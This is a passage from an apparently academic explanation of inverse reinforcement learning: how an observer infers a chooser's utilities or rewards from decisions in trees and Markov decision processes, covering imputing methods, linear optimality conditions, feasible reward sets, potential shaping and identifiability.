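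With $k$ hidden decisions of $m$ options each, there can be $m^k$ pieces. Hansen and colleagues ran most of their tests on a fairly small problem, with 25 unknown utilities and two decisions. The early decision has four options and comes up in 16 situations. The chooser then sees one of seven results and makes a late decision with three options. One run through the problem shows the late decision for only one of the seven results. The decisions for the other six stay hidden, which leaves up to $3^6 = 729$ pieces for that early choice. If the observer has seen one early choice in each of the 16 situations, there are up to $729^{16}$ combinations, or about $6 \times 10^{45}$. Many of them would not be best for any utility vector, but the observer would have to find out which. Hansen and colleagues never implemented the exact method.

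All of this difficulty comes from the chosen side. On the rejected side the observer can get the exact answer cheaply by adding an unknown for the value of each hidden decision. For someone who accepts job X, call the value of the second decision $t$ and write

$$t \ge y, \qquad t \ge 0.5, \qquad x \ge 0.6t$$

A pair $(x, y)$ is feasible if some $t$ satisfies all three, which again gives an area of 0.625. Each hidden option adds only one inequality, so the total grows in proportion to the size of the tree. FLUF's lower bounds are therefore looser than they need to be. The trick fails on the chosen side because $t$ would have to be at most the maximum, which is again a union.

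### Guessing the missing choices

Hansen and colleagues instead guessed what the chooser would have done and then treated the strategy as fully observed, which they call *imputing*. The guesses supply coefficients for earlier decisions, but the methods include inequalities only for decisions the observer saw.

A guess about the hidden decision is safe if that decision follows the option the chooser rejected, but not if it follows the option they took. If the chooser accepts job X, guessing job Y gives $x \ge 0.6y$ and guessing the gamble gives $x \ge 0.3$. Both inequalities are true whatever the chooser would have done, because job X has to be at least as good as applying with either plan. If the chooser applies and doesn't get in, guessing job Y gives $x \le 0.6y$ and guessing the gamble gives $x \le 0.3$. Only one of these has to be true, so a wrong guess can exclude the chooser's real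 utilities.

| What the observer saw | Exact area | Relaxed | Guess: job Y | Guess: gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts job X | 0.625 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Applies, doesn't get in | 0.375 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the second row, either guess throws away a fifth of the vectors that could be correct.

The first of the two imputing methods, *Utility Iteration*, uses a provisional utility vector to guess the choices at hidden decisions. It starts with the last decision in every observation, where the inequalities are exact because nothing later is missing, and picks a vector from the region they define. It then works out what a chooser with those utilities would do at each hidden decision and uses the answers to write inequalities for an earlier decision. These inequalities narrow the region, and the method picks a new vector from it for the next observation. When it has used all the observations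 of one decision, it moves to the decision before.

In the three-outcome example, the exact inequality from the second decision leads to a provisional vector of about (0.31, 0.69, 0.69). Under this vector, option 1 would be worth 0.65 after the second result and option 2 would be worth 0.58. Utility Iteration therefore uses option 1 as its guess, and with that guess the first decision gives $v_3 \ge v_2$.

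The second method, *Imputing by Comparison*, assumes that the chooser picks similar prospects in different situations. For each option at a hidden decision, it calculates the outcome probabilities and compares them with those the chooser accepted at the same decision in other situations. The guess is the option whose probabilities are closest to any of these, as measured by the sum of squared differences. Hansen and colleagues also considered Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, but rejected it because it gives extra weight to differences between small probabilities.

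In the example, the observed choice led to the three outcomes with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. After the second result, option 1 would give 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, a distance of 0.18 from the observed choice. Option 2 would give 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, a distance of 0.14. Imputing by Comparison therefore guesses option 2, while Utility Iteration guesses option 1 from the same evidence. Neither guess does any harm here, because the hidden decision is effectively on the rejected side. Each method finds one of the two inequalities that define the exact region and misses the other.

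Both methods need some initial evidence. After a single failed application in the job-and-course tree, Utility Iteration would start from the middle of the square, where job Y and the gamble are worth the same. Imputing by Comparison would have no earlier choice to compare with. Hansen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming every observation includes a choice at every decision.

Comparison can also mislead when one situation is much better than another. Hansen and colleagues point out that the worst option in a good situation may look very much like the best option in a bad one. The method would then predict that the chooser takes the worst option in the good situation.

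Wrong guesses can leave the observer with no feasible vectors, even if the chooser is perfectly consistent. Suppose the person from the previous section, with $x = 0.25$ and $y = 0.2$, applies because they intend to gamble. They don't get in, and the observer guesses job Y and writes $x \le 0.6y$. Later someone offers them both jobs and they take job X, so $x \ge y$. The two inequalities can both hold only if both jobs are worth 0, and if the inequalities are strict, they can't both hold. When this happens, both imputing methods delete an observation, even though the error is in the guess. Hansen and colleagues describe a version of Utility Iteration that would try other guesses until the inequalities were consistent, but its worst-case running time is exponential in the number of decisions multiplied by the number of observations.

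### How well guessing works

Hansen and colleagues compared the two imputing methods with FLUF on the problem with 25 utilities. The simulated chooser always maximised expected utility under a fixed set of utilities, which the experimenters had picked so that different situations called for different choices. They ran each method ten times with 200 observations per run, and the method could use only the latest 100. The late decision can arise in 448 situations, so the observations never covered the whole strategy.

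They scored the methods in three ways. The first was the expected utility of the predicted strategy, calculated with the chooser's real utilities and compared with that of the chooser's own strategy. The other two were the share of choices predicted correctly, first with every situation counting equally and then with more weight on likelier situations. The shares below are the weighted ones, which were generally slightly higher.

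| | FLUF | Utility Iteration | Imputing by Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at the start | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Expected utility reached | 0.98 after 22 observations | 0.99 after 34 | 0.99 after 32 |
| Early decision, share correct | about 0.8 | 0.97 to 1 | 0.97 to 1 |
| Late decision, share correct | 0.98 after 50 observations | 0.98 after 53 | 0.98 after 39 |

Almost all of the difference between the three methods comes from the early decision. Nothing follows the late decision, so all three methods use exact inequalities there and do about equally well. At the early decision, FLUF has to relax its constraints. It predicted about 80% of choices correctly after two observations and then stopped improving, while the imputing methods kept improving until about the 35th observation. The experimenters deleted almost no observations in these runs, so bad guesses rarely led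 to contradictions.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that imputing is more accurate than relaxing and also faster, meaning that it needs fewer observations. The evidence for accuracy is good, at least on this problem, but the evidence for speed is weaker. FLUF levelled off sooner, at a slightly lower expected utility, and reached 98% on the late decision slightly sooner than Utility Iteration. FLUF and Utility Iteration each took less than 40 minutes of computing time per run, while Imputing by Comparison took ten hours.

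A further test added a third decision before the other two, which hid more of the chooser's strategy. Over the first 100 observations, while the chooser's preferences stayed fixed, Utility Iteration predicted about 95% of the new decisions correctly. FLUF's accuracy moved between 40% and 80% without improving, while random guessing among the three options would have scored 33%. Even so, the strategy that FLUF predicted was worth 0.97, compared with 0.99 for Utility Iteration, so many of its mistakes must have been between options of nearly equal value. Whether relaxation is good enough therefore depends on whether the observer wants to advise the chooser well or predict exactly what they will do.

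The largest test used the problem with 121 utilities, on which FLUF never finished the first observation. Utility Iteration took about 16 hours for a run of 200 observations. Its predicted strategies were worth between 0.83 and 0.91 after the first ten observations, but the chooser's preferences drifted slightly during this test, so problem size may not explain all of the shortfall. On the smaller problem with the same kind of drift, the range was 0.86 to 0.96. Utility Iteration correctly predicted about half of the choices at two decisions, one with five options and one with four, and about 70% at the other two, which had four and three options.

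Imputing by Comparison needed about 60 hours for the same number of observations, and Hansen and colleagues completed only one run. They suggest storing the coefficients between observations, since the probabilities never change. That would speed up all three methods from the second observation onwards, but FLUF would still have to process the first observation in full.

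## How does the method carry over to Markov decision processes?

The backward procedure starts from the last decision, but a Markov decision process may not have one. A chooser can return to the same state many times, so the value of a choice depends on later choices, which can include the same choice again. The observer can still derive linear inequalities, but must work out the values of all the states together.

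### A choice that comes up every year

Suppose a chooser has job X and decides every year whether to stay or quit. Quitting leads to a one-year course and then permanently to job Y. Job X gives a reward of $r_1$ per year, the course gives nothing, and job Y gives $r_2$ per year. The discount factor is 0.9, and the chooser stays.

A chooser who stays for ever collects $r_1$ every year, and the discounted years add up to $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \ldots = 10$. A chooser who quits collects $r_1$ this year, nothing next year and $r_2$ from then on, which adds up to $0.81 + 0.729 + \ldots = 8.1$ discounted years in job Y. The amounts of $r_1$ and $r_2$ are therefore $(10, 0)$ for staying and $(1, 8.1)$ for quitting. The chooser stayed, so

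$$10r_1 \ge r_1 + 8.1r_2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r_1 \ge 0.9r_2$$

If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, this leaves 55% of the square of candidate reward pairs. The factor is 0.9 because the course takes a year. If it took ten, staying would show only that $r_1 \ge 0.35r_2$.

The chooser could also plan to quit next year, or in twenty years, but these plans don't require extra inequalities. Next year the chooser will be in the same state with the same options, so if quitting isn't worth it now, it won't be then.

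### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell generalised this comparison in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A policy is optimal exactly when the chooser can't gain in any state by departing from it for one step and then returning. Their rewards depend only on the state, so the unknowns form a column $R$ with one reward per state.

The observer also needs the probabilities of moving between states. For each action $a$, the table $P_a$ has a row for each state $s$ that lists the probability of each next state if the chooser takes $a$ in $s$. $P_\pi$ is the corresponding table for the chooser's policy $\pi$. Its row for $s$ is copied from the table for the action that $\pi$ picks in $s$.

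Let $V$ be the column of values of the states under the policy. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the chooser goes next:

$$V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$$

A state's value can depend on itself here, so the observer solves all the equations together instead of filling in the values from the ends, as in a tree. The solution is $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse equals $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \ldots$, so its entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the discounted number of visits to $s'$ by a chooser who starts in $s$. In the example, with the states in the order job X, course, job Y, the rows of the inverse are $(10, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 9)$ and $(0, 0, 10)$.

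The rest of the derivation takes only a few lines, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in lecture slides. Taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following the policy is worth $R(s) + \gamma (P_a V)(s)$. Following the policy throughout is worth $R(s) + \gamma (P_\pi V)(s)$. The chooser collects $R(s)$ either way, so it cancels, and so does $\gamma$. This leaves $P_\pi V \ge P_a V$, and substituting for $V$ gives

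$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ \ge\ 0 \qquad\text{for every action } a$$

with one inequality for each state.

For quitting job X, the row of $P_\pi - P_a$ is $(1, -1, 0)$, because the chooser will be in job X next year under the policy $\pi$ and on the course after quitting. Multiplying by the visit counts gives $(10, -1, -9)$. The course has a reward of zero, so the inequality is $10r_1 - 9r_2 \ge 0$, which is the earlier one divided by $\gamma$.

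If no single departure from the policy improves on it, then no other plan does. When a plan departs several times and then returns to the policy for good, removing the last departure does not make the plan worse. The same argument then applies to the departure before it, and so on until none remain. If a plan never returns to the policy, switching back to the policy after $n$ steps changes only the rewards after that point, and discounting makes those negligible as $n$ grows.

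With $N$ states and $m$ actions, the observer has $N(m-1)$ inequalities to check, since comparing the policy's own action with itself gives $0 \ge 0$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) writes the condition in this row-by-row form, with every constraint linear in the rewards. Kim and colleagues use a 20-by-20 grid with five actions, for which the observer would need at most 1,600 inequalities. Comparing the chooser's policy with every other policy would involve $5^{400}$ policies, or about $4 \times 10^{279}$.

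The coefficients 10, −1 and −9 sum to zero, as they do in a tree. The process never ends, so every plan has the same total number of discounted steps. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that a constant reward therefore satisfies every inequality, whatever the policy. Strict inequalities would exclude constant rewards, but according to *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they hold exactly when the policy is the only optimal one.

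*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes three cases. In the first, no non-zero reward makes the policy optimal. In the second, some do, but other policies always tie with it. In the third, infinitely many do, and under some of them the policy is strictly best. The first case can't arise if the process never ends and each state's reward can be set independently, because a non-zero constant reward makes every policy optimal. It can arise when the observer builds rewards from weighted features. For example, if there is only one feature, and the chooser seeks it out in one state and avoids it in another, only a weight of zero fits.

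### Rewards that repeat

A decision tree is an MDP in which no state comes up twice. Other MDPs differ mainly in using the same unknown reward every time the chooser visits a state. A decision tree for staying in job X or quitting over 30 years would have 31 endings, one for each year in which the chooser might quit and one for never quitting, whereas the MDP has two unknown rewards. This reduction assumes that the twentieth year in job X is as rewarding as the first. If the chooser gets bored, the observer would have to include years served in the state, which brings back many of the unknowns.

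Discounting also changes the inequalities. In the original job-and-course tree, the chooser applied for a course with a 60% chance of success, which gave $0.6y \ge x$. If each step takes a year and the chooser receives an outcome's utility only once, job Y comes a year later than job X. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the inequality becomes $0.54y \ge x$, and the feasible area falls from 0.225 to about 0.203.

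### Feature expectations

Even one reward per state can be too many to infer. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where the features of a state might include whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. The driver's reward in state $s$ is then $w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features and $w$ their unknown weights. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals that the chooser expects to collect:

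$$\mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\ \Big|\ \pi\Big]$$

The value of a policy $\pi$ is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. In one experiment, Abbeel and Ng divide a 128-by-128 grid into 64 blocks and use one feature per block, which reduces the number of unknowns from 16,384 to 64.

To write Ng and Russell's condition in terms of features, let $\mu(s,a)$ be the feature expectations of a chooser who starts in state $s$, takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. If the policy picks $a$ in $s$, then for every other action $b$

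$$w \cdot \big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\big) \ \ge\ 0$$

Each inequality restricts the weight vectors to a half-space. The pairs $(10, 0)$ and $(1, 8.1)$ in the job example are feature expectations, with one feature for being in job X and one for being in job Y. Their difference, $(9, -8.1)$, gives the coefficients of the inequality. If a policy sometimes takes $a$ and sometimes $b$ in the same state, the inequality becomes an equation, as it did when the chooser made opposite choices in the tree.

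An observer who knows the policy and the transition probabilities can calculate feature expectations exactly. Otherwise, Abbeel and Ng average the discounted feature totals over observed runs. The runs don't have to be very long. If features lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the steps after the first 66 add less than 0.01 to a feature expectation.

### Behavioural equivalence classes

In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum define the *behavioural equivalence class* of a policy as the set of weight vectors under which it is optimal. This is the feasible region for an observer who knows the whole policy. The class of a set of demonstrations uses only the half-spaces from the demonstrated states and actions, so it is at least as large as the policy's class.

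The grid world has two rows of three cells. The top left cell is the goal, where a run ends. The top middle cell is grey and the others are white. From the top right cell, the chooser could reach the goal in two moves by crossing the grey cell, but instead takes four moves, going down, along the bottom row and up.

Let $w_0$ be the weight of a white cell and $w_1$ that of a grey one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the feature expectations are $(4.095,\ 0)$ for the detour and $(1.81,\ 0.9)$ for the short cut. The chooser took the detour, so

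$$2.285w_0 - 0.9w_1 \ge 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w_1 \le 2.539w_0$$

This and $w_0 \le 0$ are the two inequalities from the first section that define the class. The chooser has to move in five cells and rejects three moves in each, which gives 15 inequalities, but the other 13 are redundant. To find redundant inequalities, Brown and Niekum remove each one in turn and check whether the rest still imply it. They do this with *linear programming*, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints.

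A single demonstration that starts in the top right cell establishes both inequalities. One that starts in the bottom row and passes through its middle cell is less informative. From that cell, the chooser goes left and then up to the goal, instead of up through the grey cell and then left. Both routes take two moves, so the observer learns only that grey is no better than white. The constraints are then $w_0 \le 0$ and $w_1 \le w_0$, which leave a wedge of 45 degrees instead of about 21. The larger wedge includes choosers who dislike both colours equally and would therefore take the short cut from the top right cell.

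Adding the same positive amount to every reward makes long routes more attractive, because the chooser collects it more often before the run ends at the goal. In an MDP that never ends, this addition would make no difference.

Brown and Niekum state that a learner who adopts any non-constant reward in the class loses nothing by the chooser's standards. This is true for rewards inside the wedge but can fail for rewards on its edges. If $w_0 = 0$ and $w_1 = -1$, the chooser's policy is optimal, but so is wandering around the white cells forever. A learner who did that would lose a great deal if the chooser in fact dislikes white cells.

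### The feasible reward set

Most earlier work on IRL used a selection rule to pick one reward. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits two papers from 2021 and 2022 with changing the goal to estimating the entire feasible reward set. Amin and Singh had already written this set as an intersection of linear constraints in 2016.

The modern description uses the *occupancy measure* of a policy, which is the discounted share of time that the chooser spends taking each action in each state:

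$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h \Pr(s_h = s,\ a_h = a)$$

These shares add up to one. A chooser who stays in job X has a share of 1 for staying and 0 for everything else. One who quits has shares of 0.1 for quitting job X, 0.09 for the course and 0.81 for job Y. If $r$ is the list of rewards, which may now depend on the action as well as the state, a policy's value is $r \cdot d/(1-\gamma)$.

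Not every list of shares is possible. The share of time in a state must match the chance of starting there and the chances of arriving from elsewhere:

$$\sum_a d(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,d(s,a)$$

where $p_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in state $s'$. These equations are linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, which is a convex shape with flat sides.

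The feasible reward set contains every reward $r$ for which the chooser's measure $d_e$ is at least as good as any other measure $d$ in the polytope, so that $r \cdot d_e \ge r \cdot d$. Kim and colleagues describe this set as the normal cone to the polytope at $d_e$, the set of directions in which no point of the polytope lies further out than $d_e$. In the job example, if the observer fixes the scale as they do, with $r_1$ and $r_2$ non-negative and adding up to one, $r_1$ must lie between about 0.47 and 1.

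This definition compares $d_e$ with infinitely many other measures. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, avoid the comparisons by introducing an extra unknown $v(s)$ for each state. In the form that Kim and colleagues gave in 2026, a reward is feasible exactly when some $v$ satisfies

$$v(s) \ \ge\ r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s') \qquad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

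$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s p_0(s)\,v(s) = \sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,d_e(s,a)$$

The inequalities make $v(s)$ at least as large as the value of the best plan from state $s$. The equation makes the average of $v$ over starting states equal to the value the chooser gets. Both can hold only if the chooser gets the best value available.

The observer used the same trick in the job-and-course tree, where an extra unknown $t$ stood for the value of a hidden decision. In the yearly example, the equation gives $v = 10r_1$ for job X. The inequalities require $v$ to be at least $10r_2$ for job Y and at least $9r_2$ for the course, so quitting is worth at least $r_1 + 8.1r_2$. Since $10r_1$ must be at least that much, $r_1 \ge 0.9r_2$ as before.

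For the 20-by-20 grid, this description has 2,000 rewards, 400 extra unknowns and 2,000 inequalities, plus the equation and the constraints that fix the scale. A computer can easily handle a problem of this size.

The linear form also makes it simple to add other evidence. Kim and colleagues include human judgements about which of two recorded runs is better, the kind developers use to fine-tune language models. Each judgement becomes a linear constraint on the difference between the two runs' total rewards. They contrast their set of rewards with another method's, which is harder to search for a particular reward because penalties for rarely seen actions make it non-convex.

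In *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) extend the description to continuous states and actions, such as those of a robot or a self-driving car. They work with costs instead of rewards and prove that the feasible set is still a closed convex cone. However, defining it now takes infinitely many inequalities, and a cost function has infinitely many values to infer. To make the problem manageable, they build costs from a finite number of known functions and impose the inequalities only at a random sample of states and actions. If there are finitely many states and the chooser always takes the same action in each, their description reduces to the kind of linear programme that Ng and Russell used.

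### States the chooser never visits

Ng and Russell's condition requires the policy to be optimal in every state, whereas the occupancy version requires this only from the states where the chooser might start. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) points out that the occupancy version's feasible set can therefore include rewards that favour a different action in states the chooser never visits, since actions there don't affect the expected return. In Brown and Niekum's grid, if the chooser always starts in the bottom right cell, the feasible set spans 45 degrees even when the observer knows the occupancy measure exactly. Reducing it to 21 degrees requires knowing what the chooser would do in the top right cell, which they never enter.

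Assuming that the observer knows the whole policy can therefore add a lot of information. Suppose that in the yearly example someone in job Y can move straight back to job X, and the observer sees the chooser stay in job X. If the observer also knows that the chooser would stay in job Y once there, then $r_2 \ge r_1$. Together with $r_1 \ge 0.9r_2$, this leaves 5% of the square. If the observer instead knows that the chooser would move back, then $r_1 \ge r_2$, which leaves 50%. An observer who doesn't know what the chooser would do in job Y has to keep both regions, which make up the original 55%.

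When an observer has seen only some runs, Amin and Singh define a reward as feasible if it makes at least one completion of the observed policy optimal. A completion assigns an action to every unvisited state. With six unvisited states and four actions, there are 4,096 completions, each with its own convex region of rewards.

In the job example, the two pieces form one convex region because the hidden choice comes after the option the chooser rejected. If an action can lead to several states, a single run may also miss a state the chosen action could have led to. The hidden choice then comes after the chosen action, as it did for the chooser who didn't get into the course, and the union of the two pieces may not be convex. The linear programme avoids this problem by assuming that the observer knows $d_e$, which covers every state the chooser could reach by following their policy.

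In practice the observer has to estimate $d_e$ from a limited number of runs. Kim and colleagues count how often each state and action occur at each step, and discount the counts. They also estimate the transition probabilities from the same runs, and loosen the constraints to allow for errors in both estimates. The inequalities leave out any action that never appears in the data, because the observer has no evidence of where it leads. Its reward is zero by default. If the chooser always stays in job X in the data, every $r_1$ in the permitted range from −1 to 1 is feasible. The inequality $r_1 \ge 0.9r_2$ depends on knowing that quitting leads to a year on the course and then job Y, which the observer can't learn from someone who never quits.

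## Which differences in utility can observation never settle?

A chooser in the job-and-course tree has only four strategies, so their behaviour can sort the square of utility vectors into at most four cells. Those cells have areas 0.225, 0.150, 0.275 and 0.350. Once the observer knows both choices, the region stops shrinking. Watching the same person go through the same tree a thousand more times only produces the same two inequalities, unless that person is exactly indifferent somewhere and switches. If every point in the square was equally likely at the start, the area that remains is on average

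$$0.225^2 + 0.150^2 + 0.275^2 + 0.350^2 \approx 0.27$$

People in the same cell can have quite different utilities. Suppose one person has $x = 0.1$ and $y = 0.6$, and another has $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0.95$. Both apply for the course and take job Y every time. If someone then offers each of them a choice between job X and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst, the first person gambles and the second takes the job. No choice in the original tree could have revealed this difference.

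A larger problem has more strategies and therefore more cells, but as long as the number of strategies is finite, infinitely many utility vectors are divided among finitely many cells. Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons an observer may be unable to tell vectors apart. *Experimental unidentifiability* means that the vectors lead to the same choices in this environment but to different choices in some other one. *Representational unidentifiability* means that they lead to the same choices in every environment. Changes of scale are one example of the second kind.

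### The vector that fits every choice

A vector of equal utilities satisfies every weak inequality from any decision tree, because someone who values all outcomes equally has no reason to reject any option. The square for the job-and-course tree excludes this vector only because the observer fixed the scale in advance.

Amin and Singh point out that someone who is indifferent to everything may behave in any way, including exactly like someone who badly wants job Y. A method that always recognised indifferent choosers would therefore have to misjudge some choosers who do care. Their definition of success only requires a method to be right about choosers who are not indifferent.

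The problem disappears if indifferent people choose at random, because they would then take every option equally often, and an observer who watched long enough would notice. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies choosers of this kind, who get a bonus for spreading their choices evenly. They therefore take better options more often but still sometimes take worse ones. A constant reward then fits only one pattern of behaviour, but many different rewards can still fit the same behaviour.

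### Rewards that differ at every step

In an MDP the chooser collects rewards along the way, so two reward functions can disagree about every step and still lead to the same behaviour. A decision tree doesn't have this ambiguity.

To construct such a pair, pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, known as its potential, and replace the reward $R$ for going from state $s$ to state $s'$ by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

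Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this *potential shaping* and require the potential to be zero wherever a run ends. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the transition probabilities.

Suppose someone lives in the city or the country and decides every year whether to move. A year that starts and ends in the city has a reward of 1, a year that starts and ends in the country has a reward of 2, and a year spent moving has a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9. If the city has a potential of 10 and the country 20, shaping changes the rewards as follows:

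| Year | Original reward | Shaping adds | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| City to city | 1 | $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$ | 0 |
| City to country | 0 | $0.9 \times 20 - 10 = 8$ | 8 |
| Country to country | 2 | $0.9 \times 20 - 20 = -2$ | 0 |
| Country to city | 0 | $0.9 \times 10 - 20 = -11$ | −11 |

Under the original rewards, this person likes the country twice as much as the city. Under the shaped rewards, they don't care where they live, but they like moving to the country and dislike moving back. With either set of rewards, they move to the country and stay there. For someone in the city, the original rewards make staying forever worth 10 and moving worth $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, while the shaped rewards make staying worth 0 and moving worth 8, so moving is better by 8 in both cases.

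This works because the additions cancel along any run. The potential that shaping adds at the end of one step, after discounting, is what it subtracts at the start of the next, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The chooser can't influence where they start, so every plan loses the same amount. This also holds when outcomes are uncertain, because the cancellation happens on each run separately. If an attempt to leave the city succeeds only half the time, one attempt is worth 4 more than staying under either set of rewards.

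In a decision tree, the same cancellation would shift the total along every path by one constant. Shaping therefore makes outcome utilities no more ambiguous, because the observer already removes such a shift by fixing the scale.

The cancellation depends on the discount factor. Suppose the person becomes much less patient, so $\gamma$ falls to 0.4. Under the original rewards, staying in the city is now worth about 1.67 and moving about 1.33, so they stay. Under the shaped rewards in the table, moving is still worth 8 and staying nothing, so they move. We could therefore tell which rewards were the real ones by observing the person's choice after a change in patience, but not after any change in the transition probabilities.

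### Changing the environment

The job-and-course tree shows how a new environment can divide an existing cell. Suppose the chooser's true utilities are $x = 0.4$ and $y = 0.8$. They apply and take job Y, which leaves the trapezium of area 0.225. The next year, the chance of getting into the course drops from 0.6 to 0.4. Applying is now worth 0.32, so the chooser accepts job X. The observer learns that $x \ge 0.4y$, and the area falls to 0.075. If the chance of admission then returns to 0.6, but the start-up now has a 75% chance of success, the chooser applies and still takes job Y, so $y \ge 0.75$ and the area falls to about 0.044. An observer who could set both probabilities freely could make the region around the true point as small as they liked.

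Amin and Singh turn this into a procedure for MDPs whose rewards depend only on the state. They first imagine an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities:

1. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs up the candidates and lets the chooser either stay in the current state or switch to the other one. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and eliminates half the candidates. A similar search finds the worst state.
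2. The experimenter makes the best and worst states permanent. In every other state, the chooser can stay or take a gamble between the two extremes.
3. The experimenter adjusts the odds of each gamble, halving the range of possible rewards each time.

With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 7 experiments for each of the two extremes and 7 for the gambles. In general, the number of experiments grows with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the precision.

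Observation can never rule out the trivial utility vector or determine the scale of the utilities. Amin and Singh prove that two non-constant rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment exactly when they become identical after each is shifted and scaled so that its worst state has reward 0 and its best has reward 1.

Real experimenters have less freedom. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, the chooser always takes a shortest path to square A. The chooser may want only A, or may also get a smaller reward from square B and go through it whenever it is on the way. Moving the walls shows that B is rewarding. Another maze shows that the chooser prefers B when B is at most 4 steps away and A is at least 11 steps away.

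They also ran simulations on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When an observer saw the complete policy in a single maze, the largest error in the inferred rewards averaged more than 5, even with the best maze and settings. After 25 random mazes, it was about 1.

Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough if the chooser randomises in the way described above. The observer then learns from how often the chooser takes each option, which is much more informative than knowing only which option is best. In a single environment, the rewards that fit a policy $\pi$ are

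$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus for spreading choices and $v(s)$ can be any number at all for each state. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves $n$ unknowns, which play the same role as the potentials in shaping.

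The same rewards must explain the choices observed in both environments. If the second environment's discount factor or transition probabilities are different enough from the first's, the only remaining ambiguity is a constant added to every reward. The scale is no longer ambiguous, because the observer knows $\lambda$ and can measure rewards against it.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a simulated problem with 10 states, 5 actions and randomly generated rewards. They first fitted rewards to the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95, starting from six random points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but didn't match the true rewards. When they added the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.25, they recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from numerical errors about a tenth as large as the earlier discrepancies. An observer who must estimate policies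 from behaviour, however, needs environments that differ substantially, because otherwise small errors in the policies cause large errors in the rewards.

Their result is consistent with the theorem that shaping leaves choices unchanged under any transition probabilities, because the theorem lets the reward depend on where an action leads. Cao and colleagues instead assume one fixed reward for each action in each state. In the example of the city and the country, shaping adds 8 to the average reward for trying to leave the city when success is certain, but only 3.5 when the chance of success is a half. No fixed reward can include both additions, so observing choices in both environments can distinguish the shaped reward from the original.

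Such rewards also allow what Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, which raises the reward for one possible result of an action and lowers it for another while keeping the average the same. For a chooser who maximises expected reward in a process that never ends, the ambiguities compare as follows:

| Change to the rewards | Can new transition probabilities reveal it? | Can a new discount factor reveal it? |
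|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant or rescaling | No | No |
| Potential shaping with unequal potentials | No | Yes |
| Redistribution between next states | Yes | No |

New transition probabilities also can't separate the rewards of two things that still always come together. Cao and colleagues give a general version of the following case. If a lesson always leads to an exam, and nothing else leads to one, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the observer can add 0.9 to the reward for the lesson and subtract 1 from the reward for the exam without changing any choice. To settle how much the chooser likes each, the observer needs either a different discount factor or an environment in which one comes without the other.

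### Predicting choices elsewhere

An observer often doesn't need to know the exact utilities. Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity that a source of data leaves with the ambiguity that a given use can tolerate. If $f(R)$ is what the observer would see under reward $R$, and $g(R)$ is what they want to know, the data are sufficient when

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \ \Rightarrow\ g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of rewards. The function $f$ sorts rewards into cells, as the four strategies do in the job-and-course tree, and the condition requires $g$ to have a single value within each cell.

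The observer can use the tree to predict that someone who applies and takes job Y would also take job Y over job X. But the observer can't predict that choice for someone who accepts job X and would have taken job Y after the course, because that person might have $x = 0.4$ and $y = 0.6$ or $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0.6$. The tree therefore fails the general condition.

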